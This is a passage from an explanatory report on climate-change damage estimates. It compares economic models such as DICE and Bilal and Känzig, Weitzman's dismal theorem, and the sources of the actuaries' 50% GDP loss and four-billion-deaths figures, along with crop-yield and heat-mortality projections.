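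*Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (Schötz, 2025) identified a separate problem. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Kotz and his colleagues did not allow for this properly, so they understated their uncertainty. When Schötz corrected for it, the results were no longer statistically significant.

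Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added a stronger control for economic trends and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated loss by mid-century fell from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Because they corrected the data and changed the method at the same time, the small fall does not show that the Uzbek error had little effect.

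*Nature* judged these changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still does not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The 19%, 62% and $38 trillion figures come from the withdrawn analysis, and the 17% figure had not passed peer review at the time of the retraction.

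The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had just used the flawed study to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Neal and colleagues used the study's equation but estimated it with national data, so the faulty Uzbek figures should not affect their results.

### How far the estimates disagree

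The last column of this table applies each loss to the earlier example, in which income per person would otherwise be 4.4 times today's.

| Estimate | Warming or scenario | Loss in 2100 | Income per person (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 3°C | 3% | 4.3 |
| DICE with Howard–Sterner damage | 3°C | 9% | 4.0 |
| Burke and colleagues | RCP8.5 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Neal and colleagues, average | SSP5-8.5 | 40% | 2.6 |
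| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53% (29–77%) | 2.1 (1.0–3.1) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the estimates are for different amounts of warming and are measured against different baselines without it. But the estimates from DICE and from Bilal and Känzig are both for 3°C, and they differ by a factor of 17. The choice between these two methods changes the estimated damage more than any plausible difference in emissions between now and 2100 would.

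Recent overviews have not resolved the disagreement. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, explains that besides adding up the costs of individual disasters, researchers have to estimate how the economy would have developed without warming and include health, productivity, adaptation, prices and supply chains. The results vary considerably with the method and the kinds of damage a study includes. PIK's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026) reports that more than 70 scientists concluded in an annual review in October 2026 that the economic and social costs are greater than researchers had previously understood.

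Damage estimates have been rising, and the damage coefficient in DICE almost doubled between the 2016 and 2023 versions. But for about 3°C of warming, DICE, the Howard–Sterner version and the scaled-down result from Burke and colleagues all give economic losses between 3 and 12%. Bilal and Känzig's 53% is a serious finding, but it needs support from other methods before it can replace that range.

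### Differences between countries

World output is a bad measure of what happens to poor people, because it counts dollars. If a group of countries with a tenth of the world's population and 1% of its output lost their entire economies, world output would fall by 1%, less than the loss that DICE gives for 2°C of warming. DICE has only one region, so it cannot show such a disaster, although Nordhaus and others have also built a regional version called RICE.

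Burke and colleagues project that under RCP8.5, average income in the poorest 40% of countries will be 75% lower in 2100 than it would be without climate change, while the richest 20% will gain slightly. Most of the difference arises because poor countries tend to be hot already.

Adding global weather to the models makes the predicted losses more even across countries, and rich northern countries lose too. Neal and colleagues' re-estimate of the original Burke model ranges from a loss of 82% in Mauritania to a gain of 139% in Greenland. When they include global weather, every country loses between 43% and 97%. Bilal and Känzig also find harm nearly everywhere, with larger losses in hot and poor countries, though they describe that comparison as noisy.

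Burke and colleagues also estimated how many countries would be poorer in 2100 than they are today. Under the same emissions scenario and estimated response to heat, the share was 5% with fast underlying growth and 43% with slow growth. A country that lost 75% of its income to warming would still be about 10% richer than now if it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, but about half as rich as now if it would otherwise have grown by 1%.

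## Can those economic models rule out catastrophe?

The best-known economic models can't rule out a collapse, because they could not have produced one at any temperature expected this century. But many of their critics have assumed a collapse instead of modelling one. The critics' most repeated figures are a loss of half the world economy and four billion deaths at 3°C of warming. The first comes from a curve that assumes total ruin, and the second from a scale for grading how bad a disaster is.

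### What a result without collapse is worth

A model's result is evidence against collapse only if the result would probably have been different had a collapse been coming:

odds after seeing the result = odds before × P(result | collapse) / P(result | no collapse)

DICE shows continued growth at any plausible temperature, so it would almost certainly show growth whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Its projections therefore hardly change the odds of catastrophe.

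The data behind the economic models are better evidence than the models' results. World output has kept growing through about 1.4°C of warming, which is a reason to doubt that another few tenths of a degree would end growth. That reason weakens as the world warms further beyond the temperatures people have experienced.

A smooth projection can also include a catastrophe without showing it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that warming destroys the entire economy. The expected loss is then 2% of output, so a modeller can add two percentage points to the damage function. The model then shows an economy 2% smaller than it would have been, although the economy would actually be either intact or destroyed. Around 2000, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer did something like this when they used a survey of experts to put a monetary value on the risk of catastrophe, which became the largest item in their estimate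 of world damage.

### Damage functions beyond the data

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that modellers had more or less made up their damage functions, with no basis in theory or data. In his view, we can therefore learn almost nothing from the models about the possibility that matters most, a catastrophic outcome. Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued in 2022 that the whole method is unsuited to a problem that involves immense risks and radical changes to the economy.

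Steve Keen and colleagues criticised the evidence behind the models' estimates. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one of Nordhaus's early estimates assumed climate change would barely affect sectors that make up 87% of the economy, on the grounds that most work happens indoors and farming is a small part of output. In an interview for *An Economist’s Dire Forecast About Just How Much Climate Change Will Impact GDP* (Doering, 2025), Tim Lenton, a climate scientist who has worked with Keen, replied that people in every sector have to eat. Farming's share of output reflects what people pay for food when it is plentiful, so it is a poor guide to what they would lose in a famine.

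Burke and colleagues, and Bilal and Känzig, measured how whole economies respond to temperature, so they did not exempt any sector. But they too had to extrapolate from modest temperature changes.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed how much depends on the extrapolation. He took the damage function from an older version of DICE and added a second, much steeper term:

share of output remaining = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)⁶·⁷⁵⁴)

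He chose the new term so that the world would lose half its output at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. The table compares the result with two quadratic functions.

| Warming | Older DICE | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 5.6% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

Weitzman's function gives slightly less damage than the current DICE at 3°C, but four times as much at 6°C. The world has warmed by only 1.4°C, so no existing data could show which curve is right. Weitzman's estimate of 50% damage at 6°C is as much a judgement as the figures he criticised.

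His curve does not make current policies look catastrophic by 2100. It gives an average loss of a little over 3% across the range of temperatures Hausfather calculated for the medium scenario. The two approaches diverge if the climate is unusually sensitive, or after 2100, when 4°C of warming becomes much more likely.

Defenders of DICE point out that anyone can replace its damage function. Simon Dietz and Stern did so in 2015, using a steeper curve. They also allowed warming to damage capital and productivity as well as current output, and considered high climate sensitivities. With these changes, the model's optimal policy included deep cuts in emissions. The reassuring results therefore depend on particular inputs rather than the model's basic design, but it is still unclear which inputs are correct.

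The people who use these results do not always know this. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, a 2023 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and the University of Exeter, reviewed large British investors' public statements on climate risk. One institution expected an orderly switch to clean energy to lower its returns by 0.2% a year, and warming of 3°C or more to lower them by only 0.1%. All the institutions in the sample warned that their figures for the hotter world probably understated the physical risk.

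Climate scientists mostly side with the critics. In a 2026 study by Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, 68 of them largely agreed that current damage functions underestimate the risks, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*. One complaint was that average temperature measures extremes poorly. The 2021 Texas winter storm, for example, caused over $195 billion in damage but barely affected the global average. The survey is good evidence that the functions leave out some damage, but weaker evidence of how much that damage would cost, which is a question outside climate science.

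### The dismal theorem

Weitzman also made a more radical argument, which became known as the dismal theorem. In Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he argued that the risk of extreme warming could overwhelm everything else in a comparison of costs and benefits. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows the climate's sensitivity, or how wide the range of possible values is. Researchers have to estimate both from limited data.
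2. This second uncertainty produces a fat tail. Even if the possible values followed a bell curve, its width would be unknown. Averaging over all the plausible widths, including very large ones, makes extreme values much likelier than under any single bell curve. More data make the tail thinner but never remove it.
3. Extreme warming could reduce consumption almost to zero, and an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/C², where C is consumption. Someone whose consumption halves then values an extra dollar four times as much.
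4. To decide how much to spend now on protecting the future, economists multiply the value of an extra dollar in each possible future by the probability of that future, then add up the results. If the value rises faster than the probability falls, the total has no limit.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose every 5°C of warming halves consumption and so quadruples the value of an extra dollar. The table compares a bell curve, centred on 3°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, with a fat tail in which the probability falls by a factor of eight each time the warming doubles. Both give a 1% chance of more than 10°C of warming.

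| Warming | Value of an extra dollar (no warming = 1) | Chance of exceeding it: bell curve | Value × chance | Chance of exceeding it: fat tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 16 | 1% | 0.16 | 1% | 0.16 |
| 20°C | 256 | 0.0000007% | 0.000002 | 0.125% | 0.32 |
| 40°C | 65,536 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 0.016% | 10 |

The expected value of an extra dollar must be at least as large as every product in its column, because the dollar is worth even more at higher temperatures. The products shrink towards zero with the bell curve, but with the fat tail they grow without limit, and the product at 80°C is over 80,000. The fat tail therefore makes the expected value infinite, and a society that took the calculation literally would give up almost everything it has today to make the future slightly safer.

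Weitzman did not recommend this. He capped the total based on how much the survival of civilisation is worth, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

### When the theorem fails

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions concerning the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The example shows why, since changing any one of several assumptions makes the expected loss finite:

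- **The tail is thin or has an end.** The infinite total comes from temperatures like 40 and 80°C, which have no physical basis. In the simple climate model that Hausfather used, the 95th percentile for sensitivity is 5.1°C.
- **Consumption has a floor.** If people can always keep at least 1% of their normal consumption, an extra dollar is never worth more than 10,000 times its usual value.
- **People are less averse to risk.** If the value of an extra dollar rises more slowly than 1/C as consumption falls, losing everything is a finite loss of welfare.
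- **Governments can learn and act.** If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, people will find out long before warming reaches 20°C, and could cut emissions faster or try to cool the planet.

Pindyck, who took part in a 2011 symposium with Weitzman and Nordhaus, thought it made little sense to put no limit on the value of an extra dollar. He showed that, with a limit, a thin tail can sometimes justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat one. The risks from asteroids and engineered diseases might also have fat tails. If every such risk has an infinite expected cost, the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

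In his article for the symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. One of those ideas still holds despite the criticism: if the worst outcomes are bad enough, a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on assumptions about the tail, where there is almost no evidence. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the social cost of carbon. It does not make a collapse more likely, because the theorem is about how much to pay to avoid a disaster and takes the probabilities as given.

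### Tipping points in economic models

A more practical response is to put tipping points into the models. The most thorough attempt is a 2021 study by Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner. They combined earlier work on eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, the loss of ice sheets, Amazon dieback and a weaker AMOC, in a model with 180 countries.

Together the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%. The researchers found a 10% chance that tipping points would more than double that cost. The largest effects came from permafrost and from methane stored under the sea floor. The researchers said most of their estimates were probably too low because the literature they relied on left out some tipping points, interactions and kinds of damage.

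Dietz and his colleagues estimate that tipping points lower world consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. They also find that a weaker AMOC brings a small economic benefit, because it cools countries that are warming. Trust and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which an AMOC shutdown combined with 2.5°C of warming removes about half the land suitable for wheat and maize. Keen, Lenton and others objected in a published letter that the small effects in Dietz's study were irreconcilable with the science. Dietz and his colleagues replied that their results were still informative as a probable lower bound.

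Much of the gap comes from how the model works. Most of its tipping points add warming or raise sea level, and ordinary damage functions convert those changes into lost income. If thawing permafrost adds 0.2°C, for instance, the model counts the income lost to another 0.2°C of warming. This may be right for permafrost, but the model cannot represent a loss of farmland that leads to export bans and war. DICE-2023 has the same limitation because the one percentage point it adds for tipping points at 3°C comes from this study.

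Other assumptions give much larger effects. In 2016 Yongyang Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek put five interacting tipping points into a version of DICE, and the social cost of carbon rose from $15 to $116 a tonne. Part of the increase came from assuming that policymakers are more averse to risk. Both studies estimate how much the chance of tipping should add to the price of carbon, and their estimates differ widely, but neither study simulates a collapse.

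### Where the actuaries' 50% came from

In January 2025 the IFoA and the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency*, which proposes that governments manage climate risk the way insurers manage the risk of bankruptcy. According to the report's publicity, the world economy could lose 50% of its output between 2070 and 2090 without immediate action. Sandy Trust, the lead author, said the report's method "shows" this loss.

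The 50% in Trust and colleagues' report comes from *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), which used a reverse stress test. In such a test, an insurer imagines its own failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. The 2023 paper assumed that the economy would be completely destroyed at 4, 5 or 6°C of warming, and drew an S-shaped (logistic) curve from small losses today to total loss at that temperature. At 3°C, the curve gives a loss of about 80% if total loss comes at 4°C and about 30% if it comes at 6°C.

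A rough calculation suggests how this leads to the headline. If "total" loss means 99%, logistic curves through those points reach a 50% loss at about 2.6°C and 3.5°C. The 2023 paper assumed warming of 0.3°C per decade, with 3°C in 2080. At that rate, the world would reach the two temperatures in about 2066 and 2096, close to the published range of 2070 to 2090. The dates would be later under Hausfather's medium scenario, which passes 3°C only around 2110.

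The 50% figure therefore follows from assuming 100%. The 2023 authors acknowledge that the curve does not model individual risks, and they list the temperature at which society stops functioning among the assumptions a user must supply. They also argue that insurers regard most assets as uninsurable at 4°C, and that without insurance there would be no economy. *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (Spratt, 2026) traces the insurance claim to remarks by one chief executive, Thomas Buberl of AXA, about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

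Trust and colleagues argue that a prudent planner should start with the highest estimate of loss and lower it when evidence shows it is too high, instead of starting low and waiting for proof of danger. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, so they plan for outcomes they consider very unlikely. This is a sensible way to decide how much risk to accept. But a number chosen this way belongs in a stress test, and the 2023 report presented its 50% as a forecast by saying "we expect" it.

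Lenton, who co-wrote *Planetary Solvency*, offered Doering a different interpretation: "a fifty-fifty chance of losing everything". He wanted to preempt the objection that people several times richer than today could afford to lose half their income. The two interpretations have the same expected loss but describe very different futures. A 50% chance of total collapse would be an extraordinary claim, and the curve doesn't support it because the curve assigns no probabilities.

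Bilal and Känzig estimate a 53% loss at 3°C, which is close to the actuaries' figure. This does not confirm the curve, because Bilal and Känzig's model has no temperature at which the economy ends.

The IFoA has continued this work in *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a recovery plan. Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan* reports a more modest figure from Britain's Climate Financial Risk Forum, which suggests that firms could treat as plausible a combined climate and nature shock that shrinks the world economy by 15 to 20% over five years. Such a shock would be an actual depression, unlike most of the losses that economists project for 2100.

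### Billions of deaths as a severity category

The death figures come from an appendix to *Planetary Solvency*, which grades possible disasters in five columns. The table shows three of them.

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion | 3°C or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion | 2°C or more by 2050 |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million | Warming limited to 2°C by 2050 |
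| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million | Limited to 1.5°C by 2050 after an overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million | Below 1.5°C by 2050 |

A clarification on the web page for IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* explains that each column of the table is a separate scale, to be read downwards. The top row therefore does not mean that 3°C of warming would kill four billion people. The clarification compares the table to a hospital's triage scale, on which a very high temperature and a failing organ can both count as critical without one causing the other. For example, the report rates the climate at 1.3°C of warming as "severe" but the effects on deaths and the economy as only "limited".

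The numbers of deaths are percentages of a world population of about 8 billion. Kemp and colleagues set the 10% and 25% thresholds for global decimation and global catastrophe, and Trust (2024), in *Planetary Solvency*, an article for *The European Actuary*, says that the scale builds on their work. Spratt reports that a colleague heard the death figures came from *Climate Endgame*, but Kemp denied having forecast any deaths. The confusion probably arose because the scale uses categories from Kemp's paper, which did not forecast deaths.

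For climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), David Armstrong McKay, who led the 2022 review of tipping points, asked one of the report's authors about the figures. The author agreed that they rest on no specific scientific analysis and described them as a hypothetical worst case to measure risk against. The IFoA's clarification goes further and says that a row is not a scenario at all, but on either account no model produced the death figures.

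The misreading was easy to make because the IFoA's own summary lists over 2 billion deaths, a 25% loss of GDP and 2°C of warming together as "Catastrophic impacts", and the report rates catastrophic or extreme climate impacts as likely or highly likely by 2050. *The Guardian* reported that there could be more than 4 billion deaths at 3°C. Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion, then helped to start a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. He has said that a British court accepted the figure as an agreed fact in a trial of climate activists.

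Spratt, who is himself alarmed about 3°C of warming, tested the claim with arithmetic. If the world reaches 2°C around 2040, two billion deaths by then would mean about 130 million a year, roughly double current annual deaths from all causes. He also doubts that a loss of output means an equal loss of life. Between 1929 and 1933 the American economy shrank by about 30%, but death rates did not rise.

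Trust and colleagues did not estimate how many people would die. Their dashboard shows present and future risk to the climate, nature, society and the economy, but they left out mortality because, they wrote, there was "very limited research" on which to base an assessment.

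## Do food and mortality models project billions of deaths?

Food and mortality models do not project billions of deaths from warming this century. One well-known estimate is that changing temperatures would cause 83 million excess deaths by 2100, in a world more than 4°C warmer. Crop models project lower yields for some staple foods, but most do not estimate how many people would starve. Claims of billions of deaths come mainly from personal judgement. The models cannot rule out deaths on that scale, because they largely leave out famine and war.

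### Six billion deaths and one billion survivors

According to Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*, Roger Hallam told the BBC in August 2019 that six billion people would die this century from slaughter and starvation, and that this was "what the science predicts". He also said that only a billion people might be left within the lifetime of today's teenagers.

Even without a climate disaster, about 60 million people die every year, which adds up to nearly five billion deaths over 80 years. The claim therefore only makes sense as a count of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the additional warming. The two figures also don't fit together well. World population was about 7.7 billion in 2019 and still growing, so six billion excess deaths would leave well over a billion people.

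The figure of one billion survivors resembles a remark by Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. At a conference in Copenhagen in March 2009, he said that estimates of the planet's carrying capacity had at last stabilised, at "below one billion people". Accounts differ on how much warming he meant. Spratt (2019), in *At 4°C of warming, would a billion people survive?*, gives 4°C. Murray, in *Climate scientists warn of "devastating" five-degree world*, reported 5°C at the time. Schellnhuber said in 2015 that he had been talking about unchecked warming of 6°C or 8°C. A carrying capacity is the number of people the planet can support, not a death toll, and a population can shrink towards it through fewer births as well as more deaths.

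In May 2019 *The Guardian* misquoted Johan Rockström as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could support "a billion people or even half of that". Spratt used those words in August to defend Hallam. In November the newspaper corrected them to "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". The corrected remark is still a grave warning, but it does not support the idea that only a billion people would survive.

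climatetippingpoints.info concluded that none of these figures came from an empirical analysis. Spratt, who wrote in 2019 that "serious research" supported Hallam, has become more cautious. In 2026 Spratt called the number of deaths at 3°C "anybody's educated guess". Hallam has not softened: Hallam, in *Good News*, writes that "effective human extinction is locked in" above 5°C.

Science Feedback asked four scientists about the claim of six billion deaths, and three rejected it. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist, knew of no simulation or analysis in the better peer-reviewed literature showing a substantial probability of such a toll. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, considered a future in which staple yields fall by 10 to 20% amid severe inequality, political instability and rapid population growth. Even then, Kerr found it hard to see how famine could kill more than tens of millions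 or, at most, the low hundreds of millions. Kerr's estimate is also a judgement, though from someone who works on food supply.

The fourth, Peter Kalmus, declined to rate the claim. Kalmus agreed that science does not predict six billion deaths but did not think anyone could confidently rule them out, especially given the possibility of nuclear war. The two positions are compatible, since scientists may be unable to rule out an outcome that they do not predict.

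### How researchers project harvests

Researchers use two main types of model to estimate how warming affects crops. Process-based models simulate a plant's daily growth based on weather, soil, water and carbon dioxide. Statistical models use past harvests to estimate how yields changed in hot, cold, wet and dry years.

Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, used statistical models. For most maize regions they fitted an equation of this form:

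change in yield = β₁ × ΔG + β₂ × ΔK + β₃ × ΔP

G is the useful warmth over the growing season, counting temperatures between 9 and 29°C. K is the harmful heat, counting the degrees by which the day's maximum exceeds 29°C. P is rainfall, and the β terms measure how strongly yields respond to each variable.

Modest warming can help maize in a cool region but ruin it in a hot one, because on hot days it increases harmful heat faster than useful warmth. For example, a summer day with a minimum of 18°C and a maximum of 34°C supplies 14.5 units of useful warmth and 5 of harmful heat. If the day becomes 3°C warmer, useful warmth rises by only 10%, to 16 units, while harmful heat rises by 60%, to 8.

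Estimates of how much the climate affects crop yields depend on the method, even for maize in the United States, where records are unusually good. *Predicting spatial and temporal variability in crop yields* attributes 42% of the year-to-year variation in American maize yields to the climate using process-based models, 51% using a regression, and 93% using a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model may have captured real patterns that the others miss, or it may have fitted some of the noise.

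### Projected yields

The most widely used process-based projections come from *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier* (Jägermeyr, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which used 12 crop models with the output of five climate models. The table gives its results for 2069–2099 under SSP5-8.5, the very high emissions scenario that is no longer plausible, next to those of a similar 2014 project.

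| Crop | Average change in global yield | Middle half of the results | Average in the 2014 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | −24% | −38 to −7% | +1% |
| Wheat | +18% | −2 to +39% | +10% |
| Soybean | −2% | −21 to +17% | +15% |
| Rice | +2% | −15 to +12% | +23% |

With low emissions, maize loses 6% and wheat gains 9%. These figures may not be final, because the outlook for three of the four crops became much worse between 2014 and 2021.

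Projected wheat yields rise partly because warming helps wheat in cold regions and partly because it responds strongly to extra carbon dioxide. Maize uses a different form of photosynthesis and benefits less from the extra carbon dioxide. Under SSP5-8.5, the air in 2099 contains 1,122 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than two and a half times as much as now. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, the world could become equally hot with much less carbon dioxide, and the projected gain in wheat yields could shrink or disappear.

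Jägermeyr and colleagues kept farm management constant, so their simulations leave out any improvement in farming methods. This probably makes the projections too pessimistic. On the other hand, global crop models of this kind do not simulate pests, diseases, weeds, river floods or ozone pollution, as *Biophysical and economic implications for agriculture of +1.5° and +2.0°C global warming* points out.

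Andrew Hultgren, Solomon Hsiang and colleagues tried to measure how farmers adapt to climate change instead of assuming that they don't. Their 2025 study in *Nature* covers more than 12,000 regions in 55 countries and six crops that supply two thirds of humanity's calories. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* describes how farmers switch varieties, move their planting dates and change their use of fertiliser. The researchers estimate that these changes offset about a third of the losses in 2100 if emissions keep rising. Even after adaptation, they find that climate change lowers yields in 2100 by 24% if emissions keep rising and by 11% if emissions fall rapidly to net zero. By 2050 the loss is about 8% in both scenarios.

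Each degree of warming reduces the world's capacity to produce food by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of present consumption. At 3°C, Hsiang says, this is "like everyone on the planet giving up breakfast". The study projects that wheat yields will decline, contrary to Jägermeyr and colleagues, and that rice yields have an even chance of rising.

The losses are steepest in the richest regions, where yields fall by an average of 41%, and the poorest, where they fall by an average of 28%. Farmers in Iowa would lose a larger share of their crop than subsistence cassava farmers, but they are better able to cope and much less likely to starve.

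### From yields to food and deaths

Like the economic losses projected for 2100, the 24% is relative to a future without climate change, so yields could still end up higher than today's. Patrick Brown, a climate scientist who also reviewed Hallam's claim for Science Feedback, pointed out that technology had raised yields by 100 to 200% while the world was already warming.

Suppose better seeds and methods would otherwise raise yields by 50% by 2100. After a 24% loss, yields would be 14% higher than now. But if world population grows from 8.3 to 10 billion, the same land would produce about 5% less food per person. To keep food per person at today's level, better seeds and methods would have to raise yields by nearly 60% before the loss.

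Farmers can also plant more land, and people can eat crops that now feed animals. But higher yields are not guaranteed. Tigchelaar and colleagues note that maize yields in the United States and China are already close to their potential, and that progress in breeding heat-tolerant maize has been modest.

How many people die when food per person falls depends on who can afford food and whether governments and aid agencies deliver it. A few researchers have modelled all the steps from climate change to deaths. In 2016 Marco Springmann and colleagues calculated in *The Lancet* that climate change would reduce the food available per person in 2050 by 3.2% and cause about 529,000 deaths that year. Most of those deaths came from people eating less fruit and vegetables, which raises the risk of heart disease, strokes and cancer. The model did not include a collapse of trade or government.

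### Harvest failures in several countries at once

People have time to respond to a gradual decline, but not to bad harvests in several major exporting countries in the same year. Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance of such simultaneous bad harvests for maize. They compared future yields with the average for 1999–2008 in each country's most productive region.

| Countries | Loss in all four in the same year | Recent climate | 2°C warmer | 4°C warmer |
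|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four exporters | More than 10% | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| Top four exporters | More than 20% | 0% | 0.1% | 46% |
| Top four producers | More than 10% | 0% | 6% | 87% |
| Top four producers | More than 20% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine supply 87% of the world's maize exports. The largest producers are the United States, China, Brazil and Argentina, which grow 68% of the world's maize. It is a mistake to write that crops will fail together in countries growing 87% of the world's maize, because that figure is the first group's share of exports.

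The 86% at 4°C mostly reflects a permanent decline in average production rather than the yearly chance of a freak disaster. In the model, average production falls by 46% in the United States, 19% in Brazil and 29% in Argentina, so an ordinary year already counts as a loss of more than 10%. Farmers, traders and governments would see this decline coming over decades. The 7% at 2°C is closer to what people usually mean by a shock.

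Tigchelaar and colleagues measured warming from the late twentieth century, when the world was already about half a degree warmer than before industrialisation. Their 4°C is therefore roughly 4.5°C above the usual pre-industrial baseline, slightly higher than the top of Hausfather's range for the new high scenario in 2100. Their 2°C is about 2.5°C above that baseline, a little below the central estimate for current policies.

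They also assumed that technology and farm management stay as they are, that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize, and that extra carbon dioxide gives no benefit. All of this raises the projected losses. They left out changes in rainfall, which would increase the losses wherever the climate becomes drier.

They also assumed that the weather varies independently between regions. Multiplying the separate chances for the four exporters at 2°C (69%, 39%, 50% and 52%) gives a 7% chance of a joint failure. But El Niño and similar patterns can disrupt the weather in several regions at once, so the real chance may be higher.

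Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) avoided that assumption in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* by using climate models that simulate all the regions together. They looked for years when the area in drought across the world's main maize areas beats the previous record by at least 5%. The chance of at least one such drought between 2026 and 2055 is over 28%, compared with about 3% if soils were not becoming drier. By 2099 it is 52% under SSP2-4.5, a scenario close to current policies, although estimates from individual climate models range from 32% to 80%.

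In about three quarters of these global droughts, no single region sets a comparable record. Several fairly bad regional droughts in the same year are enough, so a government watching only its own fields could miss the danger. Li and colleagues measured the area of dry soil but did not calculate maize losses. Argentina, China and India show little increase in drought and could partly make up for losses elsewhere.

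### Storage, trade and export bans

The world normally copes with a poor harvest by drawing on stored grain and moving food to where it is short. Tigchelaar and colleagues project that at 4°C of warming, maize production in the four exporting countries would fall by 139 million tonnes. This is more than the world's maize exports in the mid-2010s but only 14% of its maize production, and maize is about a third of all cereals. The immediate danger is to countries that depend on imports.

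Trade can magnify a harvest loss for importing countries. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of maize, of which its people eat 70 and it exports 30. If the harvest falls by 10% and its people eat as much as before, exports drop from 30 to 20 tonnes, a fall of a third. If the government then bans exports to keep prices down at home, foreign buyers get nothing, although the country still harvested 90% of its usual crop.

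During the food crisis of 2006–2008, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports while importing countries made it cheaper to buy from abroad, so supply fell as demand rose. According to research that Tigchelaar and colleagues cite, these policies account for roughly 9 percentage points of the 83% rise in the international price of maize. The effect was larger for wheat and rice.

*Current food trade helps mitigate future climate change impacts in lower-income nations* combines 60 crop and climate simulations with the 2010 pattern of trade in wheat, maize and rice, and finds that trade reduces poorer countries' losses. Because the study holds that pattern fixed, it cannot show what would happen if exporters stopped selling.

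The review *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* casts doubt on whether storage and trade would cope with more extreme conditions, especially if stocks are low and governments restrict exports. A global grain reserve equal to three months of consumption would run out in two and a half years if every harvest fell 10% short of consumption. Three disastrous harvests in a row would therefore be much harder to cope with than one, and the yearly probabilities in the table do not show how often bad years would occur in a row.

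### How temperature curves become death projections

Heat kills mainly by straining people who are already old or ill, and so does cold. If researchers plot death rates against daily temperature, they usually get a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths on mild days. To project deaths, they apply the curve to a future climate:

extra deaths = Σ population × [f(future temperature) − f(present temperature)]

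Here f is the risk of death at a given temperature, and the sum runs over every day and region.

Suppose a city of 10 million people will have 30 more days at 35°C each year and 10 fewer freezing days. If each hot day causes 0.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people and each freezing day causes 0.3, the net increase is 9 per 100,000, or 900 deaths a year. Now suppose people become richer and buy air conditioning, which halves the effect of heat. The net increase falls by two thirds, to 300 deaths a year.

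Projections therefore depend heavily on adaptation. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries to measure how income and local climate flatten the curve relating temperature to death rates, then projected deaths for 24,378 regions. In these projections, cold places benefit from warming, while hot, poor places suffer the largest losses.

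The study's central projection for very high emissions is 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100. Without the benefits of higher incomes and adaptation, the rate would be about three times as high. In a world of 10 billion people, 73 per 100,000 is about 7 million deaths a year. If the rate rose in a straight line from zero in 2020, the total by 2100 would be about 290 million. The total would probably be lower, because most of the damage comes late in the century.

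Carleton and colleagues value the deaths caused by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide at $36.6, but this figure is quite uncertain. The middle half of their estimates ranges from a benefit of $7.8 to damage of $73.

The estimate of 83 million deaths comes from *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), in which R. Daniel Bressler added temperature-related deaths to the economic model DICE. That is the number of excess deaths between 2020 and 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C. With 2.4°C of warming, the estimate is about 9 million. Interpolating between the two gives roughly 20 to 30 million for the 2.9°C that Hausfather calculated for current policies.

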